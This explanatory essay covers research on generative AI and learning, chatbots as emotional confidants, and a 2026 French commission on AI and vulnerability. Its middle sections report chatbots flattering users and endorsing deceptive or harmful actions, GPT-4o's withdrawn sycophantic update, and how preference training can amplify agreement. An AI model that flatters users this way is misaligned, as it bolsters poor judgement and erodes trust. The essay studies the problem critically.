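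During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this harm, but the students who used it still lost their lead. Grades earned with AI were therefore a poor guide to how much students had learned.

This is the best experimental support for Gaillard's warning, but some of the damage may have come from copying mistakes. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most GPT Base users just asked for the answer, and that the program got it right only 51% of the time. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but a pupil who copies a correct answer still misses the practice.

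### Trials that found learning gains

The newest experiments are more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned 211 American undergraduates to work with or without AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. They then all took a multiple-choice test without AI. Those who had been given access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. The difference is 0.28 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile.

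A week later, in an unannounced second test, the AI group was still 0.21 SD ahead, and its unaided essays were 0.24 SD better. Both gains narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The essay result is reassuring for anyone who shares Gaillard's distrust of multiple-choice tests. Some students broke the rules on the first test, more of them in the AI group, but nobody did in the second session. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the rule-breaking explains about a fifth of the initial gain.

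The averages combine students who used the AI in very different ways. About 61% of the AI users treated it purely as a tutor, mostly asking for explanations, and they kept most of their advantage in the test. Another 9% had it do the work. Their first essays were 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but a week later that lead had disappeared. This group was only a handful of people, and they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

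Both groups in this experiment had the same time to study, and most students used all of it. At home, students can stop when the homework is done. The amount a student learns is roughly hours of study multiplied by learning per hour. If AI raised learning per hour by 10% but cut the hours by 20%, the student would learn 12% less (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). Something like this may be happening. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the problems it could solve, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained.

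The largest trial covered whole university courses, with 7,200 students in 55 classes. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let teachers design AI tools for their own classes and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which a term later. Many teachers built coaches that asked questions before explaining anything, and others had AI play a client or a manager whom students had to interview. In exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision, scores rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of classes.

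The plausible range for the student figure is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, and nearly all the courses were in applied science and mathematics. Students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the trial compared well-designed AI with whatever students were already doing. It provides little evidence about a world without AI, but it does refute any claim that learning with AI must weaken the learner.

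Pooled results suggest a modest benefit at most. Contractor and Reyes average 14 other studies and find a gain of 0.19 SD. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines ten studies and finds a gain of 0.14, with a range from −0.18 to 0.47, so harm is possible. Some of those studies let students keep the AI during the test. Such averages can also be unreliable. An earlier meta-analysis on ChatGPT and learning was retracted this year, according to the reference list of *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated analysis of AI in mathematics teaching.

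### Which uses help and which harm

The average hides so much that experiments comparing different uses of the same tool are more helpful. Contractor and Reyes collected several, and the results below all concern later work without AI.

| What learners did | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used a tutor that withheld answers | Researchers, at random | 0.18 SD better than with the ordinary chatbot |
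| Followed a structured series of prompts | Researchers, at random | 0.78 SD better |
| Took notes while using AI | Researchers, at random | 0.13 to 0.14 SD better |
| Received written advice on using AI | Researchers, at random | 0.22 SD better in one experiment, no gain in another |
| Used a tutor that guided them in stages | Researchers, at random | Same knowledge gains as with ChatGPT |
| Asked for hints instead of answers | Learners | 0.29 SD better |
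| Copied and pasted heavily | Learners | Worse than the average without AI |
| Finished homework fastest with AI | Learners | Suffered most of the loss in exam scores |

People learn when they use AI for explanations, hints or extra practice and still do the exercise themselves, but they tend to learn less when it supplies the answer or the essay. AI tools designed to help people learn do not always do so, as the staged tutor shows. In the trial by Li and colleagues, one teacher kept rewriting a prompt because the AI continued to give away answers. Gaillard's sentence about delegated skills is therefore true of one common way of using AI, but not of AI use in general.

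For adults the evidence is thinner. *Le simple fait de passer 10 minutes à utiliser un outil d'IA*, a report on the French technology site Developpez.com, describes an experiment in which ten minutes with AI left people more likely to give up on hard tasks when they then had to work without it. The experiment shows a quick change in persistence, whereas a skill mastered years ago might take years to fade. In one of the workplace studies that Contractor and Reyes cite, programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test without it. After patent lawyers had worked with an AI drafting assistant, only the senior ones did better work on their own, which gives some unexpected support to Gaillard's advice to medical students.

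## Chatbots as confidants and the 2026 commission

Gaillard worries about attachment to chatbots as well as lost skills. In a 2025 interview with *Le Monde*, which Labourdette quotes in English translation, he said that AI creates a strong bond similar to the one between patient and therapist, known in psychoanalysis as "transference". He said the bond is also very comfortable because the machine "will often go along with you".

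In transference, a patient redirects feelings from earlier relationships onto the therapist. A woman whose father was cold and critical may take her therapist's silence for contempt. The therapist tries to help her notice the pattern, which sometimes means disappointing or contradicting her. Sessions end on time, and the treatment is meant to end eventually. If Gaillard is right, someone who confides in a chatbot forms the attachment but gets none of this help.

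His comparison is loose in one respect, because therapists usually distinguish transference from the therapeutic alliance, which is the patient's trust in the therapist and their agreement on goals. A person can trust a chatbot and find it useful without treating it like a parent. Researchers measure the alliance with questionnaires, but transference is much harder to measure, so trials can test only part of what Gaillard describes.

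He had already told Le Quotidien du Médecin, after his election to the Académie in 2024, that a doctor's work goes beyond simulated empathy. Govrin (2025) makes a similar psychoanalytic argument in *Beyond the black box*, that algorithms cannot replace a therapist who works with the unconscious. In *Le Monde*, Gaillard accepted that a chatbot might still help people without replacing anyone. He saw a "therapeutic virtue" in immediate, cheap help because it lets young people who are suffering take the first step and confide. He also warned of addiction and wanted human professionals to do more monitoring.

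By November 2026 he sounded more severe. In the AFP dispatch published by Blick, he described an emotional relationship that may replace human interaction, with a system that is always available and whose only intention is to keep the user online. He had praised this easy access in 2025 but now presented it as part of the danger. The two views are compatible, since a first conversation at three in the morning may help someone even if the hundredth does not.

 

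### Are human confidants any better?

Labourdette thinks that critics of chatbots compare them with idealised people. Real people, he says, harass, dominate and abuse one another, and whole families refuse to recognise a child's account of incest because the truth would upset their balance. A machine that agrees could give someone in that position the confidence to think independently of the group. In response to the argument about transference, he says that people project old wounds onto other people, but are protected with a machine because they know it is not a person. On dependence, he says that patients also come to depend on their analysts and on psychiatric drugs.

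He is right that chatbots should be compared with the help people would otherwise get, which is often none. According to Université Laval (2026), one Canadian in six under the age of 35 reports having used AI for mental-health support. But Gaillard compares the chatbot with a therapist, who has training and professional duties. His argument does not require human beings to be perfect, and the example of an abusive family does not count against therapists.

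A better reply is that a chatbot that agrees with everyone will support the bully as readily as the victim. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and their colleagues compared 11 leading models with human respondents. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

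The participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again. The experiment measured intentions after one conversation, so it cannot show how months of flattery affect a marriage. But confidence grew without better judgement, which is a serious problem for Labourdette's hope that confidence will lead to critical thinking.

### Where the flattery comes from

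Gaillard's remark about keeping users online suggests that companies build flattery in to hold people's attention. Some may, but ordinary training can produce it without any such plan. Developers show human raters two answers, A and B, and fit a scoring program so that the probability of a rater preferring A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Suppose raters choose the more agreeable answer 55 times in 100. The gap between the scores is then about 0.2. Developers next train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

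e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreement increase by a factor of about 7.4, so a chatbot that agreed half the time would agree 88% of the time. Real training is messier, but the example shows how a slight human preference can produce a strong tendency in a chatbot.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Because a chatbot can become flattering without its maker intending it, regulators who want less flattery need to test how chatbots behave.

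### Loneliness and therapy

To test the effects of longer use, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial, reported in March 2025, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

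This pattern fits Gaillard's warning, but participants decided for themselves how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier overall. The randomised comparison of topics is more informative, and it only partly supports his account. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot, so confiding in a chatbot may not be what causes dependence.

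Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, did much better. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They gave 106 people access for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. About two-fifths of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot, but the remaining benefit was large.

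Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists. They knew it was a program, so Labourdette is probably wrong that this knowledge prevents a strong bond, and Gaillard is right that one forms. In this trial, however, the bond accompanied recovery. Staff watched the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or Therabot gave an unsuitable answer. The result supports Gaillard's call for professional monitoring, but it is little evidence about ordinary, unsupervised chatbots. The trial also did not compare Therabot directly with a therapist.

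### The commission of 2026

On 20 February 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, asked the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a state advisory council, to set up a commission on generative AI and vulnerabilities. Its three leaders were Gaillard, the addiction psychiatrist Amine Benyamina and the computer scientist Serena Villata, who uses AI to analyse propaganda and hate speech. In an interview for CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables*, Villata said the aim was to extend a national discussion about digital technology and democracy that Macron had opened in late 2025.

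The nine members held 55 hearings with health professionals, researchers, companies, regulators and child-protection groups. On 10 November, six months after the mission letter's deadline, they delivered a 177-page report with 18 recommendations, according to 01net's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026).

Parts of the report resemble Gaillard's commentary. One heading in the contents list published by the Élysée describes emotional attachment to AI as a "unilateral projection", which is close to his idea of transference. Another warns of isolation fed by "inauthentic relationships", the kind of judgement Labourdette objects to. But the commission included another psychiatrist and a neuropsychologist, so nobody can credit these passages to Gaillard alone.

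In the online summary of the commission's report, *Protéger sans empêcher*, the Conseil de l’IA et du numérique states that 92% of adolescents spend more time on these tools than they would like. Technomedia's *Intelligence artificielle : un rapport préconise des tests indépendants* (2026), a journalist's account of the full report, gives the result more exactly: 92% of French teenagers who use generative AI say this about at least one of the tools studied. The summary also cites MIT researchers for a 55% fall in "cognitive amplitude" when people write with chatbots, but the MIT essay study measured connectivity between brain regions, and lower connectivity is not the same as lower mental ability.

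### What the commission recommended

The commission's most far-reaching proposal would require companies to prove that a consumer chatbot protects its users before they sell it in Europe. The EU's AI Act already requires prior assessment of systems it classes as high-risk. The commission would extend this to generative AI for the general public, including assistants inside social networks, but would exempt professional tools. Experts from several disciplines would take part in the assessments. Checks would continue after release, particularly after each major change, and authorities could withdraw a product that failed.

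Benyamina compared this to the authorisation a medicine needs before it goes on sale. The comparison works better for sycophancy than for emotional dependence. Testers could measure sycophancy before release by putting thousands of prepared questions to a new model and counting how often it endorses bad behaviour. For dependence, checks after release matter more, because it takes weeks or months to develop. A trial like MIT's lasts four weeks, and the company may have changed the model again by the time it ends, whereas a drug remains the same molecule after approval.

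Those checks depend on another recommendation, that authorities and accredited researchers get access to data on how companies train their models and make money, and on how people use the models. Without that access, independent researchers must recruit their own volunteers or rely on a company's cooperation, as MIT did with OpenAI.

The commission would also limit sycophancy and excessive anthropomorphism from the design stage. According to Lui's *La flatterie des chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a French magazine, companies would have to turn off by default the features that make a chatbot seem too human, and tell users more clearly that they are talking to a machine. The Therabot result suggests that labels alone will not prevent attachment. It also supports limiting only excessive anthropomorphism, because a therapy program with no warmth might work less well.

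For services open to minors, the proposals include turning off notifications, location tracking, the microphone and the camera by default, and blocking dangerous requests. Schools would teach pupils about AI from primary level and set aside time for each child to write or solve a problem alone, without AI. Setting aside this time fits the evidence on delegated schoolwork better than a general ban would.

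Other recommendations concern democracy. On this subject, Gaillard told AFP that chatbots are becoming sources of information whose quality nobody guarantees. The report cites a test in which the British think tank Demos asked five AI tools about the Scottish elections, and 109 of the 320 answers contained factual errors. The commission wants a code of conduct for candidates and a national protocol for responding to manipulated information.

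### An economy of cognition

Social networks make money from the time people spend looking at a screen, a business model economists call the attention economy. The commission fears that generative AI will lead to an "economy of cognition", in which companies profit from people's reasoning, reactions and decisions. A user who asks for help with a letter about unpaid rent has revealed a money problem, and the answer could steer that user towards a loan. The commission would therefore ban disguised advertising in answers. According to Lui, it would also let people see what a system has inferred about them.

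The commission presents this economy as a possibility and describes the business models of generative AI as still developing. The press was less cautious. In Blick's headline, a psychiatrist says that AI flatters you to monetise your brain, and Lui argued that flattery is already a business model. Whether flattery is profitable depends on how the company earns its money. Longer chats add computing costs but no revenue when subscribers pay a fixed fee, whereas they can bring in more advertising revenue from users who see adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, so Gaillard's description of a system built to keep people online may become more accurate than it was when subscriptions were the main source of income.

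### From the mind to regulation

Gaillard first discussed AI in relation to the mind and health, presenting mental illness as a consequence of augmentation, and later in relation to schools and medical training. His remedies in those years were largely personal. He wanted people to read and doctors to learn before they delegate. The commission, by contrast, starts from the principle that users and their families should not bear the burden of protection. Gaillard had likened AI to writing, which he considers a great success, but the commission mainly compares chatbots to drugs and would regulate them in a rather similar way.

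Treating AI as a health question lets researchers measure harm to individuals and lets regulators draw on their long experience with unsafe products. It is less useful for questions about jobs, copyright or the security risks of powerful models, which were outside the commission's task. The minister, not Gaillard, set that task, asking about risks to the public, especially minors. Macron was already campaigning to keep children under 15 off some social networks. Politicians had already framed the debate around health, so a psychiatrist who talked about dependence suited it.

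His influence on the coverage is easier to show. He told AFP that cognitive weakening was the first issue, and Blick, 01net and Lui repeated the sentence. Lui left out his name and presented the co-chair's remark as the concern of all nine commission members.

### The response

Before he had the commission's report, Macron said that uses of AI should be banned if they put children at risk. He was speaking in an interview that *Les Échos* put online on 9 November, as La Télé's *Macron veut interdire l'IA aux enfants en cas de risque* (2026) reported. His position went further than the report, whose title means "protecting without preventing".

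The companies responded mainly through a charter planned for the Paris Peace Forum on 10 November. OpenAI and Anthropic were due to join, and the commitments were to include independent evaluation and access to data. Macron said companies would accept the principle of checking models before children use them. These promises closely resemble the commission's recommendations, but the Élysée had prepared the charter before the official handover, and the resemblance doesn't show which influenced the other.

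Most early articles reported the proposals without questioning them. 01net, Technomedia and Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026) quoted neither a company's reply to the report nor an independent critic. The commission anticipated the most likely complaint by insisting that it did not want to shackle the French or European economy. Gaillard warned that if France did not take these decisions, it would have to endure the consequences.

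The government had announced no decision by 12 November, according to 01net. Lui noted on 20 November that the proposals had no legal force and depended partly on agreement in Europe. Olcina (2026) reported on 1 September, in *ChatGPT, Reddit et Roblox dans le viseur de l’Europe*, that ChatGPT will face the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act from January 2027, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Those rules include yearly risk assessments, independent audits and data access for approved researchers. They overlap with the commission's proposals, but the EU had settled on them ten weeks before Gaillard and his colleagues delivered their report.
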